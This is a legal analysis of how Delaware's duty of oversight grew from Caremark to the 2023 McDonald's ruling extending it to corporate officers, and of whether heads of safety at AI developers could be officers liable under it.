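# Corporate officers' duty of oversight after the 2023 McDonald's decision, and whether it reaches AI safety executives

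## Officers, directors and the duty of oversight before 2023

The duty of oversight requires the people who run a company to make a good-faith effort to learn of serious problems inside it and to respond to them. They owe this duty to the company and its stockholders under corporate law. A stockholder who sues over it usually wants those managers to personally compensate the company for a loss. For sixty years, Delaware courts developed the duty in cases about boards of directors. In January 2023, the state's Court of Chancery held that it also binds officers, in a suit against the head of human resources at McDonald's.

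The 2023 McDonald's decision raises the question of whether a head of safety at an AI developer could be personally liable for ignoring a danger in their own department. By mid-2026 no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, so any answer has to start from ordinary oversight law, which judges developed mostly in cases about price-fixing, payments to doctors and money laundering.

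### Who runs a Delaware company

Stockholders own a corporation's shares but do not manage it. They elect a board of directors, and under Delaware's corporation statute the company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" that board. In a large company, managers run most of the business under the board's direction. Allis-Chalmers, a maker of electrical equipment, had more than 31,000 employees and 24 plants when its stockholders brought the first of the oversight cases, *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co.* Justice Wolcott (1963) wrote that its fourteen directors met for a few hours once a month to review financial summaries and set general policy, while department managers set the prices of particular products.

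The law requires board authorization for only a few kinds of decisions. In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Chancellor Allen (1996) listed mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the choice and pay of the chief executive. Officers and the employees under them make nearly all other decisions. An officer is someone the company appoints to a senior management post, such as chief executive, treasurer or general counsel. A title alone does not always determine who counts as an officer, and the tests have their own case law. One person can be both an officer and a director, as four of the fourteen directors at Allis-Chalmers were.

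Caremark had its headquarters in Illinois, the bank AmSouth in Alabama, and First Niles, which owned a single-branch savings bank, in Ohio. Delaware law applied to the duties of their directors and officers because all three were incorporated there. In the United States, the law of the state of incorporation governs those duties, wherever a company has its offices. Founders can choose any state, and most large companies have chosen Delaware. The usual explanation is its specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, where judges sit without juries and can draw on an unusually large body of precedent. Appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

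Chancery is a court of equity, meaning its judges apply general principles of fairness to particular facts. The Delaware Courts' *A Short History of the Court of Chancery* describes the state's chancellors as judges who avoid broad rules and prefer specific holdings. No statute sets out the duty of oversight, for example, so lawyers have to piece it together from judicial opinions about a handful of companies in trouble.

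### Care and loyalty

Directors and officers are fiduciaries, which means the law holds them to a higher standard because they manage something for the benefit of others. They owe a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Corporate Counsel's *Corporate Officers' Role in Corporate Governance* defines the duty of care as considering all reasonably available material information and acting with the care of an ordinarily prudent person in the same position. The duty of loyalty requires them to act without a conflicting interest, in good faith, and in a way they honestly believe is best for the corporation.

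Directors are seldom held liable for carelessness. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors made their decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. A plaintiff who cannot rebut that presumption loses, however badly the decision turned out. Chancellor Allen wrote in *Caremark* that a judge may think a decision anything from "stupid" to "egregious" and still have no ground for holding a director liable, provided that the process behind it was rational or a good-faith effort to advance the company's interests. A plaintiff who attacks the process must show gross negligence, which in Delaware corporate law means something close to recklessness.

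Courts do not extend this leniency to disloyalty, such as when a manager puts a personal interest ahead of the company's. Justice Jacobs (2009) considered a clear example in *Gantler v. Stephens*. The board of First Niles had put the company up for sale. One bidder, Cortland, wrote that it would remove the sitting directors if it won, and it asked for due diligence documents. According to the complaint, William Stephens, the chairman, president and chief executive, never sent them and told the board about the problem only after Cortland had withdrawn. The court thought it reasonable to infer from these allegations that he was protecting his own position.

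### Derivative suits and motions to dismiss

When a manager's breach of duty costs the company money, the right to sue belongs to the company. Boards do not often sue their own members or the executives they picked, so a stockholder can sue on the company's behalf. In this kind of suit, called a derivative suit, any recovery goes to the company.

The board normally decides whether the company sues, so a stockholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must either ask the board first or show that the board could not have judged the request impartially. The second route, called demand futility, requires detailed factual allegations at the start of the case, and many derivative suits fail at that stage.

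Defendants usually respond to a complaint with a motion to dismiss, which the judge decides before hearing any evidence at trial. The judge takes the well-pleaded facts (specific allegations, as opposed to bare conclusions) as true, draws every reasonable inference in the plaintiffs' favour, and dismisses only if the plaintiffs could not win on any set of facts they might prove.

Most of the famous rulings on oversight came on motions to dismiss, and a decision that a claim survives such a motion is not a finding that anybody did anything wrong. When the Delaware Court of Chancery let a suit over Disney's hiring of Michael Ovitz go forward, it said it had determined only that the facts, "if true, arguably support" the claims. In the McDonald's case, the claim against the officer survived in January 2023, but on 1 March the same court dismissed the lawsuit, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery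 Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) records, so the allegations never went to trial.

### How the duty of oversight grew

The business judgment rule protects decisions. It is less obvious what should happen when a loss comes from something the board never considered because the directors did not know employees were breaking the law.

From 1956 some employees of Allis-Chalmers conspired with other manufacturers to fix prices and rig bids for power equipment. The company and four employees pleaded guilty, and stockholders sued to make the directors cover the resulting losses. The stockholders could find no evidence that any director had known of the conspiracy. They argued instead that two government decrees from 1937, in which the company had agreed to stop fixing prices on certain generators and condensers, should have put the board on its guard.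 The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this argument because only three of the directors had heard of the decrees, and those three had satisfied themselves that the company had never done what the decrees forbade.

Directors may trust their subordinates, Wolcott wrote, "until something occurs to put them on suspicion that something is wrong". A board that ignores such a warning may well be liable, but without one it has no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage". The directors' case was helped by how quickly they acted once they had grounds for suspicion. Grand jury subpoenas arrived in November 1959, and by February 1960 the board had issued an antitrust policy and the company's lawyers had begun meeting the employees concerned.

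The weakness of this rule is that directors are safest from liability when bad news never reaches them, because only a warning triggers their duty.

Allen dealt with that problem in 1996. Caremark was a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. It paid doctors for consulting and research, and some of those doctors referred patients to it. Federal law forbids paying for the referral of patients on the public Medicare and Medicaid programmes. The company pleaded guilty to one felony of mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all. Allen read the 1963 decision narrowly, as letting directors and senior officers assume that employees are honest unless there are grounds for suspicion. He did not think it excused a board from finding out what was happening in its own company, because a board cannot supervise without relevant and timely information. A sensible board also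 could not overlook the 1991 federal sentencing guidelines, which had raised the penalties for corporate crime and offered reductions to companies with compliance programmes.

Chancellor William Allen concluded in Caremark (1996) that a director must try in good faith to make sure the company has an information and reporting system that the board considers adequate. How detailed the system should be is a matter of business judgment, and no system catches everything. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" to exercise oversight would show the lack of good faith that liability requires. Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. He thought this difficulty was probably good for stockholders, because capable people would otherwise be less willing to serve on boards.

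Lawyers still call these suits Caremark claims, although the Caremark directors did not lose. Allen was deciding whether to approve a settlement that consisted mainly of promises about future compliance, and he approved it largely because he found the claims "extremely weak". His account of the duty was one trial judge's prediction of what the Delaware Supreme Court would hold.

The Delaware Supreme Court addressed the question ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about the bank AmSouth. Two men had used accounts there to run a Ponzi scheme, bank employees had failed to file the suspicious activity reports that federal law requires, and the bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties. The stockholders who sued conceded that no warning signs had reached the directors, but argued that the board had never set up proper controls. However, their complaint relied on a consultant's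 report that described a compliance department of nineteen professionals, a compliance officer who gave the board a presentation every year and a board committee that reviewed the programme every quarter. The controls had failed, but the board had tried to oversee compliance. Justice Holland wrote that the plaintiffs were trying "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith", and the court affirmed the dismissal.

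*Stone* also set out the rule in the form courts still use. Directors are liable for poor oversight if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or if they had such a system and "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations". In either case, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Consciously disregarding a known duty is bad faith, which is worse than gross negligence.

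Allen had treated oversight as part of the duty of care, but Holland, writing for the Supreme Court, placed it under the duty of loyalty, a change that later mattered for officers. He reasoned that good faith is part of loyalty and that someone who knowingly neglects a duty is not acting in good faith. A person can therefore breach the duty of loyalty without gaining financially. The change also affects liability, because a company's charter may free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

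### The two kinds of claim

Vice Chancellor Laster (2023), in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, called the two kinds of oversight claim information-systems claims and red-flags claims. An information-systems claim alleges that a fiduciary knowingly failed to try to set up a way of learning about problems. A red-flags claim alleges that a fiduciary knew of warning signs and consciously did nothing about them.

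Suppose the directors of a bus company know that no report from the repair shops ever reaches head office, and they never try to arrange for one. Brakes fail, people are hurt and the company pays. A stockholder who could show all this would have an information-systems claim. If the repair shops instead reported every month that the brakes on one model kept failing, and the directors read the reports but knowingly did nothing and left those buses on the road, the stockholder would have a red-flags claim.

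An oversight claim fails against directors who tried to oversee the company but did it badly. They may have used a clumsy reporting form, or read the reports and honestly but wrongly concluded that the faults were minor. That may be negligent, even grossly negligent, but it is not bad faith, which the claim requires. How a plaintiff proves a director's state of mind is a separate and difficult question.

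### What *Gantler* settled and what it left open

In all three cases the court ruled only on directors. The Allis-Chalmers plaintiffs also named four employees as defendants, including the manager of the division where the price-fixing took place, but never served them with the suit, so the Supreme Court did not have to decide what a manager in that position owed the company. A grand jury had indicted two Caremark officers, but the stockholders sued the board. Allen wrote that information should reach senior management as well as the board, "each within its scope", but he was discussing the liability of directors.

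*Gantler* came closer, holding that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors. Earlier decisions had assumed or implied this, but Jacobs wrote, "We now explicitly so hold." The plaintiffs had sued Stephens as both an officer and a director. They had also sued Lawrence Safarek, the treasurer of First Niles, who was not on its board. The claim against Safarek survived because he had allegedly helped to stall the bidders and depended on Stephens's goodwill to keep his job. In a footnote, the court added that the consequences of breaching these duties could still differ for officers and directors. At that time, Delaware let a company's charter protect directors, but not officers, from damages for breach of the duty of care.

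Under *Gantler*, officers owe the same duty of loyalty as directors, and under *Stone*, oversight is part of that duty. Many lawyers therefore assumed that officers also owed a duty of oversight.

But there were reasons to hesitate before extending the duty to officers. The officers in *Gantler* were accused of actively sabotaging a sale, not of failing to notice or report a problem. Allen had also tied the duty to the board's supervisory role under the corporation statute, which covers the whole company. A treasurer or head of human resources has no comparable authority, since each runs one department and answers to a superior.

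Some lawyers doubted that officers and directors should be treated alike. Skinner (2016), in *Fiduciary Incongruity*, argued that the court's equation of the two groups left important questions unanswered, given how corporations really work. A commentator at the law firm Allen Matkins rejects the equation outright, arguing that officers, unlike directors, are agents of the corporation, so their duties come from agency law. The objection has some force, but agency law also supports part of a duty of oversight. An agent has to keep the principal informed of material facts, and for an officer that means passing bad news up to a superior or to the board.

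Before 2023, practitioners and academics widely believed that officers owed a duty of oversight, but no Delaware court had "definitively articulated" that duty, as the law firm O'Melveny put it in *Officer Oversight Liability* (2023). The Court of Chancery decided the question in the McDonald's case "as a matter of first impression", according to Micheletti (2023) in *The Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers, Like Directors, Owe a Duty of Oversight*.

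## The McDonald's decision: facts, reasoning and objections

David Fairhurst was Global Chief People Officer, the head of human resources, at McDonald's from 2015 until the board dismissed him in November 2019. He did not sit on the board. McDonald's had more than 200,000 employees, and its franchisees had about two million more.

Stockholders, several of them benefit funds of a Teamsters union local, sued him on the company's behalf. They alleged that he had allowed a culture that condoned sexual harassment to develop, and that this had led to lawsuits and damaged the company's reputation. The facts below were never proved at trial. They come from the complaint and from company records that stockholders obtained before suing.

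### The allegations against Fairhurst

Stephen Easterbrook became chief executive in March 2015 and promptly promoted Fairhurst, a close friend from the company's London office. According to the complaint, the two encouraged a "party atmosphere" at the Chicago headquarters, where executives hosted weekly open-bar happy hours and male employees routinely made women uncomfortable. Former managers reported that human resources leaders ignored complaints about co-workers and executives, and some said they feared retaliation for complaining.

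The public warnings began in October 2016, when more than a dozen restaurant workers filed coordinated complaints of harassment and retaliation with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. Later that month, workers walked out in more than thirty cities. A second round of EEOC complaints followed in May 2018, and workers in ten cities held a one-day strike that September.

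Fairhurst's conduct also drew complaints. At a party for human resources staff in November 2018, he pulled a female employee onto his lap in front of more than thirty colleagues, several of whom reported him to the compliance department. When the board's audit committee discussed this in December, Easterbrook told it that an employee had described an earlier act of harassment, in December 2016, and that Fairhurst had already been warned about drinking at company events. Although McDonald's had a zero-tolerance policy on harassment, the committee accepted Easterbrook's proposal that Fairhurst keep his job and lose half of his target bonus for 2018. Fairhurst signed a "Last Chance Letter", which recorded that he had broken McDonald's standards of conduct and put the company "at significant risk".

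In 2019 management and the board began to work on the problem. That June, the general counsel, the chief communications officer and Fairhurst sent a board committee a memorandum about the EEOC complaints and the company's response, which included a review of the anti-harassment policy, new training, a hotline for franchise workers and an end to mandatory arbitration of harassment claims. Fairhurst could cite the memorandum as proof that he had acted, but after signing it he could hardly claim that he had not known about the complaints.

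The board dismissed Fairhurst in November 2019, at the same meeting where it settled Easterbrook's departure over a relationship with an employee. Laster wrote in his January 2023 opinion that the dismissal was for cause, and he inferred from this a third act of harassment. The minutes record no reason, and the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*, from March 2023, describes the dismissal as without cause. The evidence for the third incident is therefore much weaker than for the other two.

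### Why officers owe the duty

Fairhurst moved to dismiss the claim, arguing first that Delaware imposed no duty of oversight on officers. Laster rejected that argument and derived the duty from several sources, beginning with *Caremark*.

Allen had justified the directors' duty partly by how seriously corporate law takes the role of the board. Laster thought the officers' role deserved the same seriousness, because officers run nearly every large company from day to day and supervise everyone below them. Allen had also reasoned that a board cannot supervise without timely information. A board meets perhaps six to ten times a year, so it gets most of its information from officers, who can pass on only what has reached them. An officer therefore has to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for gathering that information, which officers also need for their own decisions.

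Allen's remaining reason was the federal sentencing guidelines, which assign much of the work of compliance to people below the board. "High-level personnel", who include executive officers and the heads of major business or functional units, must make sure the company has an effective compliance programme, and specific people among them must take overall responsibility for it. Whoever runs the programme day to day must have adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board or one of its committees.

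The guidelines helped to create a new senior post, the chief compliance officer, whose job is to find out whether a company's people are breaking the law and report the findings. Laster thought it hard to defend a duty of oversight that binds only directors. A part-time director who reads a summary every quarter would owe the duty, but the chief compliance officer, whose whole job is oversight, would not.

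The argument refutes the rule Fairhurst needed, that no officer can ever owe the duty, but it does not show that every officer owes it. A court could have limited the duty to officers who monitor the rest of the company, such as compliance chiefs, and excluded the heads of sales or finance. The difference hardly matters for a head of safety at an AI developer, who would probably owe the duty under the narrower rule too, provided that he or she is an officer.

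Extending red-flags claims to officers took less argument. Allen had read *Allis-Chalmers* as protecting senior officers as well as directors, so both should lose that protection once they have grounds for suspicion. Officers are also much more likely than directors to see warning signs, because they are at the company every day.

*Gantler* supports the same result more directly, because it held that officers owe the same duties as directors. Laster cited half a dozen articles and treatises that had already concluded that those duties include oversight. The law firm Morris James is more cautious, noting that *Gantler* did not address oversight and only "paved the way" for the McDonald's ruling. The inference from *Gantler* holds if "the same duties" means the same in every respect, which Fairhurst disputed.

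Agency law provides a separate basis for officers' duty of oversight because it requires an agent to keep the principal informed. In *Hampshire Group v. Kuttner* (2010), Chancery judge Leo Strine held that officers must tell a superior officer or the board material information about the matters entrusted to them. A red flag is almost by definition such information.

The agency argument strongly supports the existence of a duty, but it is awkward on how much fault makes an officer liable for damages. An agent's duty covers facts he should have known as well as those he knew, and Strine would have imposed liability for gross negligence. Laster adopted the duty to report from agency law but not its lower standard of fault.

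He also relied on three federal decisions involving bankrupt companies. In 2008, a bankruptcy court in Delaware let a trustee sue Brian Licastro, the in-house general counsel of World Health Alternatives, for failing to set up a system that would catch false financial reports. In 2016, a bankruptcy court in California let a similar claim proceed without separating what the defendants had done as officers from what they had done as directors. These two cases are weak support because the companies were incorporated in Florida and California, and the judges used Delaware law only as guidance.

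The third decision carries more weight. Tower Air was a Delaware corporation, and in 2005 a federal appeals court allowed a claim against officers of the airline who had allegedly done nothing when its director of safety told them about faulty maintenance and missing repair records. The judges wrote that "lives are on the line" and that only bad faith could explain such passivity. The facts resemble a dispute about AI safety, but the director of safety had raised the alarm, and the trustee sued the officers who had allegedly ignored it. The court was also "less sure" that the officers' failure to tell the directors would have been enough to support a claim.

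Laster's last argument was about accountability. He asked the reader to imagine an officer telling the board that he had no obligation to gather information or report problems. The directors would correct or remove him. In practice they may find out only after the damage, and if officers owed no duty of oversight, the board could dismiss the officer but could not sue him for the loss on that ground. A trustee running a bankrupt company would face the same obstacle. The argument therefore concerns suits by the company itself, which are harder to oppose than the stockholder suits many people dislike. But Laster probably overstated the gap in accountability, because under *Hampshire* a board could already sue an officer who withheld material information through gross negligence or disloyalty, whether or not *Caremark* applied to officers.

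### The case for confining the duty to directors

Fairhurst's lawyers made a better argument than the opinion's tone might suggest. Smith, Katzenstein & Jenkins' *David Fairhurst's Reply Brief in Support of His Motion to Dismiss* (2022) accepts that officers and directors owe the same fiduciary duties, but argues that what those duties require depends on whose job it is to act. For example, Delaware's statute gives the board the decision to sell all of a company's assets. If a conflicted board approves a bad sale, stockholders can sue the directors who voted for it, but not the officers merely because they also owe a duty of loyalty.

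On this view, oversight is also the board's task, because it means monitoring the officers who manage the company. The lawyers cited a 2007 Chancery decision in which the court explained *Caremark* by the board's position at the top of the chain of command. An officer has a superior who can give orders, cut pay or end the job. Nobody inside the company supervises the board in that way, so a duty enforced by lawsuits makes more sense for directors than for officers.

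The lack of clear precedent also helped the brief's argument. In 2018, nine years after *Gantler*, a Chancery judge wrote in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about contaminated ice cream, that Delaware courts had "yet to decide" the nature and scope of an officer's duties when oversight fails. He would have had no reason to write that if *Gantler* had plainly settled the question.

Laster answered the chain-of-command point by noting that companies have several layers of supervisors. A senior manager who oversees several teams can hold a junior manager responsible for supervising one of them badly, and a board can do the same with an officer. His answer seems right, and it shows why the comparison with an asset sale is weak. An officer cannot approve an asset sale because the statute reserves that decision to the board, but no statute reserves supervision to the board, and Fairhurst supervised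 a large department every working day. The lawyers were right that the same duty requires different things of different people. Laster agreed, and he generally limited an officer's duty to that officer's own area.

Vice Chancellor Laster reasoned that earlier decisions applying the duty of oversight to directors did not show that officers lack it. He compared the lack of precedent to black swans, which Europeans thought did not exist until they reached Australia and saw some. Precedent was lacking partly because, before 2004, Delaware's statute treating service to a Delaware company as consent to be sued in the state did not cover officers. Even after that changed, plaintiffs were slow to name officers as defendants.

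Both sides cited a 2009 Chancery decision about the insurer AIG. Two senior AIG executives had allegedly known of fraudulent schemes in the businesses they ran and kept quiet. The plaintiffs said the case showed that officers could face oversight claims. Smith, Katzenstein & Jenkins replied that both men were also directors, and that the court had upheld the claims against them as directors. Laster thought each side was partly right about the decision, which leaves open whether officers can face such claims. The court had ruled on the two men as directors, but they had learned of the fraud as officers, and their failure to tell the independent directors was the kind of failure an officer's duty would cover.

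### From the duty to a claim against Fairhurst

Laster found that officers owe a duty of oversight, then had to decide how much fault makes an officer liable for breaching it. He saw respectable arguments for a standard lower than bad faith, because officers work full time, know their departments far better than directors do, and earn much more for the work. But judges are prone to hindsight, one person can be held liable for a large company's losses, and capable people may refuse jobs that carry such a risk. Delaware courts have usually found these objections more persuasive, and Laster followed them, holding that officers, like directors, are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith.

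The plaintiffs' oversight claim rested on red flags alone, so they needed facts suggesting that he knew of the warnings and deliberately did nothing.

On the question of what Fairhurst knew, his lawyers complained that the plaintiffs had spent about one page of an 84-page brief on the claim against the officers and had listed the red flags as warnings to the directors. They said the complaint amounted to arguing that Fairhurst must have known because of his job. Laster largely accepted that argument and found it sufficient. He wrote that coordinated EEOC complaints followed by a walkout in thirty cities were "massive red flags" for the head of human resources, and that it was not reasonable to infer that such a person was unaware of them. A judge could reason the same way about a head of safety who claimed not to know of a danger that the company's own workers had publicly protested.

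The inference that he had deliberately ignored the warnings rested on three kinds of evidence. Employees had said that his department disregarded complaints and that they feared retaliation. The company's records did not show that he had reported harassment to the directors before June 2019, and the judge took this as a sign that he had not. The third kind was his own behaviour, since Laster reasoned that someone who harasses employees could well ignore harassment by others.

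The claim was weaker for 2019, when Fairhurst helped write the June memorandum and gave presentations to the board committee. He might have been working in good faith by then, or making only a token effort. Laster did not decide when any liability would end.

It is hard to say how the claim would have fared without the personal misconduct. Laster stated the rule in general terms, writing that a fiduciary who has notice of serious misconduct and ignores it has breached a duty. But in analyzing Fairhurst's state of mind, he discussed the harassment first and at greatest length. Plaintiffs would rarely have evidence of that kind against a safety executive, since a person can neglect a dangerous model without doing anything personally disgraceful.

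### Harassment as a breach in its own right

The plaintiffs also argued that, apart from any failure to supervise others, Fairhurst had been disloyal to McDonald's by harassing employees himself. The same incidents were therefore relevant both as evidence that he had ignored warnings about others and as breaches of duty in themselves.

Fairhurst replied that he had never meant to harm McDonald's. Laster answered that a fiduciary also acts in bad faith when he deliberately pursues some purpose other than the company's good. He quoted Allen's earlier remark that hatred, lust, envy and pride can lead a fiduciary astray as surely as greed. Someone who harasses an employee is serving himself and exposes the company to lawsuits. A New York court had reached the opposite result in a 2018 suit involving the broadcaster Fox, but it was applying New York's narrower idea of loyalty.

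Laster expected critics to say that the ruling would open the Court of Chancery to ordinary employment disputes. He thought that unlikely because the claim belongs to the company. A harassed employee cannot bring it against an officer of a solvent employer, and a stockholder must meet the requirements for a derivative suit. This part of the ruling would reach a safety executive only for personal misconduct, such as hiding test results to protect a bonus. An executive accused of ignoring a danger would face the oversight claim instead.

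### Bainbridge's criticism

Stephen Bainbridge, a corporate law professor at UCLA, attacked the ruling two weeks later in *Delaware Court's McDonald's Opinion* (February 2023). He thought *Caremark* had been a mistake from the start. In his view, Allen expanded directors' liability by taking advantage of a case that nobody would appeal, and misread *Allis-Chalmers*, a precedent that bound him. Later judges moved the duty from care to loyalty and kept widening it. Bainbridge conceded that each step had "a certain logic", including the extension from directors to officers, but he warned that together they might bring all of corporate law under *Caremark*.

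A trial judge could not have acted on the first part of Bainbridge's objection, because the Delaware Supreme Court had adopted *Caremark* in *Stone*. The objection also fits this case badly, because the plaintiffs accused Fairhurst of ignoring red flags, and Laster traced that kind of claim to *Allis-Chalmers* (1963) rather than *Caremark*. Even under the *Allis-Chalmers* rule, which Bainbridge prefers, a director who ignored obvious warnings could be liable. His objection to *Caremark* would count for more against an information-systems claim.

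Bainbridge's objection about subject matter is stronger. Oversight law began with breaches of law and accounting rules, and in a 2009 case about Citigroup, Chancellor William Chandler warned that letting stockholders sue over poorly monitored business risks would lead judges to second-guess business decisions. In Bainbridge's view, Fairhurst and his colleagues knew about the harassment and handled it poorly, which was a bad business decision rather than a failure of oversight. He thought employment law should have dealt with it severely.

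Laster partly answered this objection in the opinion. The business judgment rule protects decisions made in good faith, and he upheld the claim because the alleged facts suggested that Fairhurst had consciously ignored the problem rather than chosen a poor remedy. Sexual harassment at work is also illegal, so the case involved more than business risk. But a bad decision can be hard to distinguish from a decision to do nothing, and a stockholder's lawyer will argue that it was the latter.

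Bainbridge also contrasted McDonald's with two recent cases in which directors had failed to oversee risks central to the business. In *Marchand*, listeria had spread through the plants of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, which recalled every product and laid off more than a third of its workforce. The other case followed crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, after which regulators grounded the fleet for twenty months and the company estimated its costs in the tens of billions of dollars. He saw some logic in using oversight law against disasters on that scale, but nothing at McDonald's had threatened the company's existence.

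Laster never claimed that it had, and his account of a red-flags claim does not require a threat of that size. The objection would also be weaker at an AI developer than at a restaurant company. A failure to contain a dangerous model could harm the public and cripple the business, as the crashes did at Boeing. Bainbridge finds cases of that kind easiest to accept, though he would still object that the defendant was an officer.

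His charge that Laster rewrote the complaint is overstated. In their complaint, the plaintiffs accused Fairhurst of breaching his duty of care through inadequate oversight, which was not enough once Laster required bad faith. But under Delaware's rules, plaintiffs must plead facts, not the correct legal label, and no Delaware court had previously said that an oversight claim against an officer needed bad faith. The plaintiffs had also argued in their brief that Fairhurst knew he was not doing his job.

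Bainbridge was most alarmed by the separate claim over Fairhurst's own harassment. He saw no "firebreak" between it and ordinary employment litigation, and he was unimpressed by the judge's assurance that derivative suits have built-in protections. He asked whether the judge meant that Fairhurst would have won if he had moved to dismiss because the plaintiffs never made a demand on the board. Less than three weeks later, the court dismissed the claims against Fairhurst on that ground. The demand requirement did protect Fairhurst, but that protection depends on who controls the company's right to sue, and it would not have applied to a suit by the board or a bankruptcy trustee.

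### The ruling as precedent

The January opinion is one trial judge's decision on a motion to dismiss, so its factual conclusions are provisional. Its conclusion that officers owe a duty of oversight is a ruling of law and does not depend on what Fairhurst did. That ruling does not bind other vice chancellors or the Delaware Supreme Court, though judges of the Court of Chancery usually follow each other's reasoning unless they have a good reason not to.

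The case's ending weakens the ruling somewhat. In March 2023 the court ruled for the nine directors in a separate opinion and dismissed the claims against Fairhurst as well. Simpson Thacher thought this raised questions about how much weight the January opinion should carry. The court could have dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not first demanded that the board sue, without ever deciding whether officers owe the duty, so a later judge who disliked the holding could call it unnecessary to the result. Fairhurst had won, so he had no reason to appeal. Like *Caremark* itself, the opinion became an influential account of the law that no higher court had reviewed in the case where it arose.

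Many practitioners, however, did not find the holding surprising. O'Melveny called it a clarification of existing precedent, and Steptoe's *Look Beyond the Headlines* makes the same case against press reports of a landmark. Both firms advise companies and executives, so they had no obvious interest in making the duty look well established. Their view also fits the opinion, which reaches a new conclusion through mostly old steps.

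Other judges have so far worked from the McDonald's decision. Vice Chancellor Will was the first to analyse an oversight claim against an officer after it, in *Segway v. Cai* in December 2023, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Court of Chancery Emphasizes High Bar for Oversight Claims Against Officers* (2023). She started from Laster's account of the officer's duty and dismissed the claim for lack of bad faith. She called the idea that officers should be easier to sue than directors "a distressing reading of our law", as quoted in The D&O Diary's *Delaware Court High Barrier for Oversight Claims Against Officers* (2023). In September 2025 the Court of Chancery let oversight claims go forward in a case about the drug maker Teligent. Bonadurer (2026), in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*, treats that ruling as a lesson for officers as well as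 boards.

All of these are Chancery decisions. In June 2023 Micheletti wrote that it was unclear whether the Delaware Supreme Court would take up the question, and the court does not appear to have endorsed or rejected the holding since. *Gantler* makes endorsement likely, because the justices would otherwise have to explain why officers owe the same duties as directors except oversight. Until they rule, an officer with enough at stake can still ask them to adopt Fairhurst's argument.

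## Who counts as an officer, and which AI safety executives do

The McDonald's holding applies to officers, so it does not cover a safety executive who is only an employee, however senior the title. Delaware has no single definition of an officer for every purpose. The corporation statute governs how a company creates its offices, while a different statute lists the officers whom a plaintiff can bring before a Delaware court. The second statute covers far fewer people, so someone can owe an officer's duties without being on its list.

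### How a company makes someone an officer

Section 142 of the corporation statute lets each company decide which officers to have. Their titles and duties come from the bylaws, which are the company's internal rules, or from a board resolution consistent with them. The bylaws or the board also determine who picks the officers and how long they serve. A company may have a chief safety officer but does not have to.

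A person is most clearly an officer when the board passes a resolution that creates the post, describes its duties and names who will fill it. But a senior officer with the necessary authority can also appoint a more junior one, as Laster (2026) noted in *Altigen Communications, Inc. v. Ryan Day*, and many companies' bylaws give the chief executive that authority. A head of safety hired by the chief executive could therefore be an officer at one company and an ordinary employee at another, with the same title and work. Private companies rarely publish their bylaws or board resolutions, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a head of safety is an officer.

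A job title is poor evidence that someone is an officer. Some large organisations, Laster wrote, have given out so many that "armies of employees can say they are vice presidents". He cited the case of Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer with that title. Aleynikov wanted the firm to pay his legal fees, which its bylaws promised to officers, but after years of litigation he failed to show that he was one. "Chief" is slightly better evidence because companies use it more sparingly, while "head of" shows only that someone leads a team.

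A person can also act as an officer without being appointed. In *Harris v. Harris* (2023), Schwager had allegedly hidden improper transactions while preparing a company's financial statements. He argued that plaintiffs could not sue him in Delaware as an officer because he had never formally been one. The Court of Chancery held that performing the role was enough. That ruling concerned jurisdiction, but a court would probably reason the same way about duties, since a company could otherwise exempt its executives by never appointing them as officers.

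Laster describes senior officers as corporate organs, meaning people through whom the company acts. On that view, an executive who can approve or block a model's release looks more like an officer than one who only makes recommendations. A board can avoid a dispute by stating in writing whether an executive is an officer. Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non-Director Corporate Officers* (2023) advises boards to define each officer's responsibilities, which also affects how far the duty of oversight extends.

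### Whom a plaintiff can sue in Delaware

A court needs power over a defendant before it can rule against that person. Most AI safety executives live in California or London and may never have worked in Delaware. Directors of Delaware companies consent to suits there by taking their seats, but the rule for officers is narrower. Under section 3114(b), in the Delaware Code's *Process; Commencement of Actions* chapter, officers who have served since the start of 2004 give the same consent only if they fit one of these descriptions:

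- They run the company or its operations (as president, chief executive or chief operating officer), manage its money or accounts (as chief financial officer, chief accounting officer, treasurer or controller), or serve as its chief legal officer.
- The company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) identify them as among its most highly compensated executive officers.
- They have agreed in writing to count as officers for this purpose.

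In August 2026 Laster applied the list strictly in *Altigen*. Ryan Day, who lived in Utah, had sold his business to Altigen and become its chief strategy officer. The company alleged that he knew three important customers were planning to leave and told nobody, and that he had a reason to keep quiet because the news could have cost him money under the sale agreement. A claim against a safety executive might similarly allege that the executive kept bad news from superiors. Laster dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction over Day, without considering whether he had done anything wrong.

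The statute covers people who do a listed job under another title. In *Harris*, the court gave the example of a chief executive called the "Grand Poobah". The statute can also cover several people who share one job. Laster imagined a company that divides the chief legal officer's work between two equals, one of whom handles compliance, and thought the statute would cover both. But a plaintiff must show that the defendant's work matches or significantly overlaps with a listed role, and fails if other people already fill that role.

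Laster named fourteen common titles that the statute does not automatically cover, including chief compliance officer, chief risk officer, chief science officer and chief people officer. A stockholder who sued a chief risk officer in Delaware would have to show that the person did the work of, say, a chief operating officer, which would be hard at a company that already has one. An executive who runs legal compliance as well as safety would be easier to sue there. Fairhurst had essentially the last of these titles, so a suit like the one against him could now fail on jurisdiction unless the company had listed the defendant among its best-paid executives.

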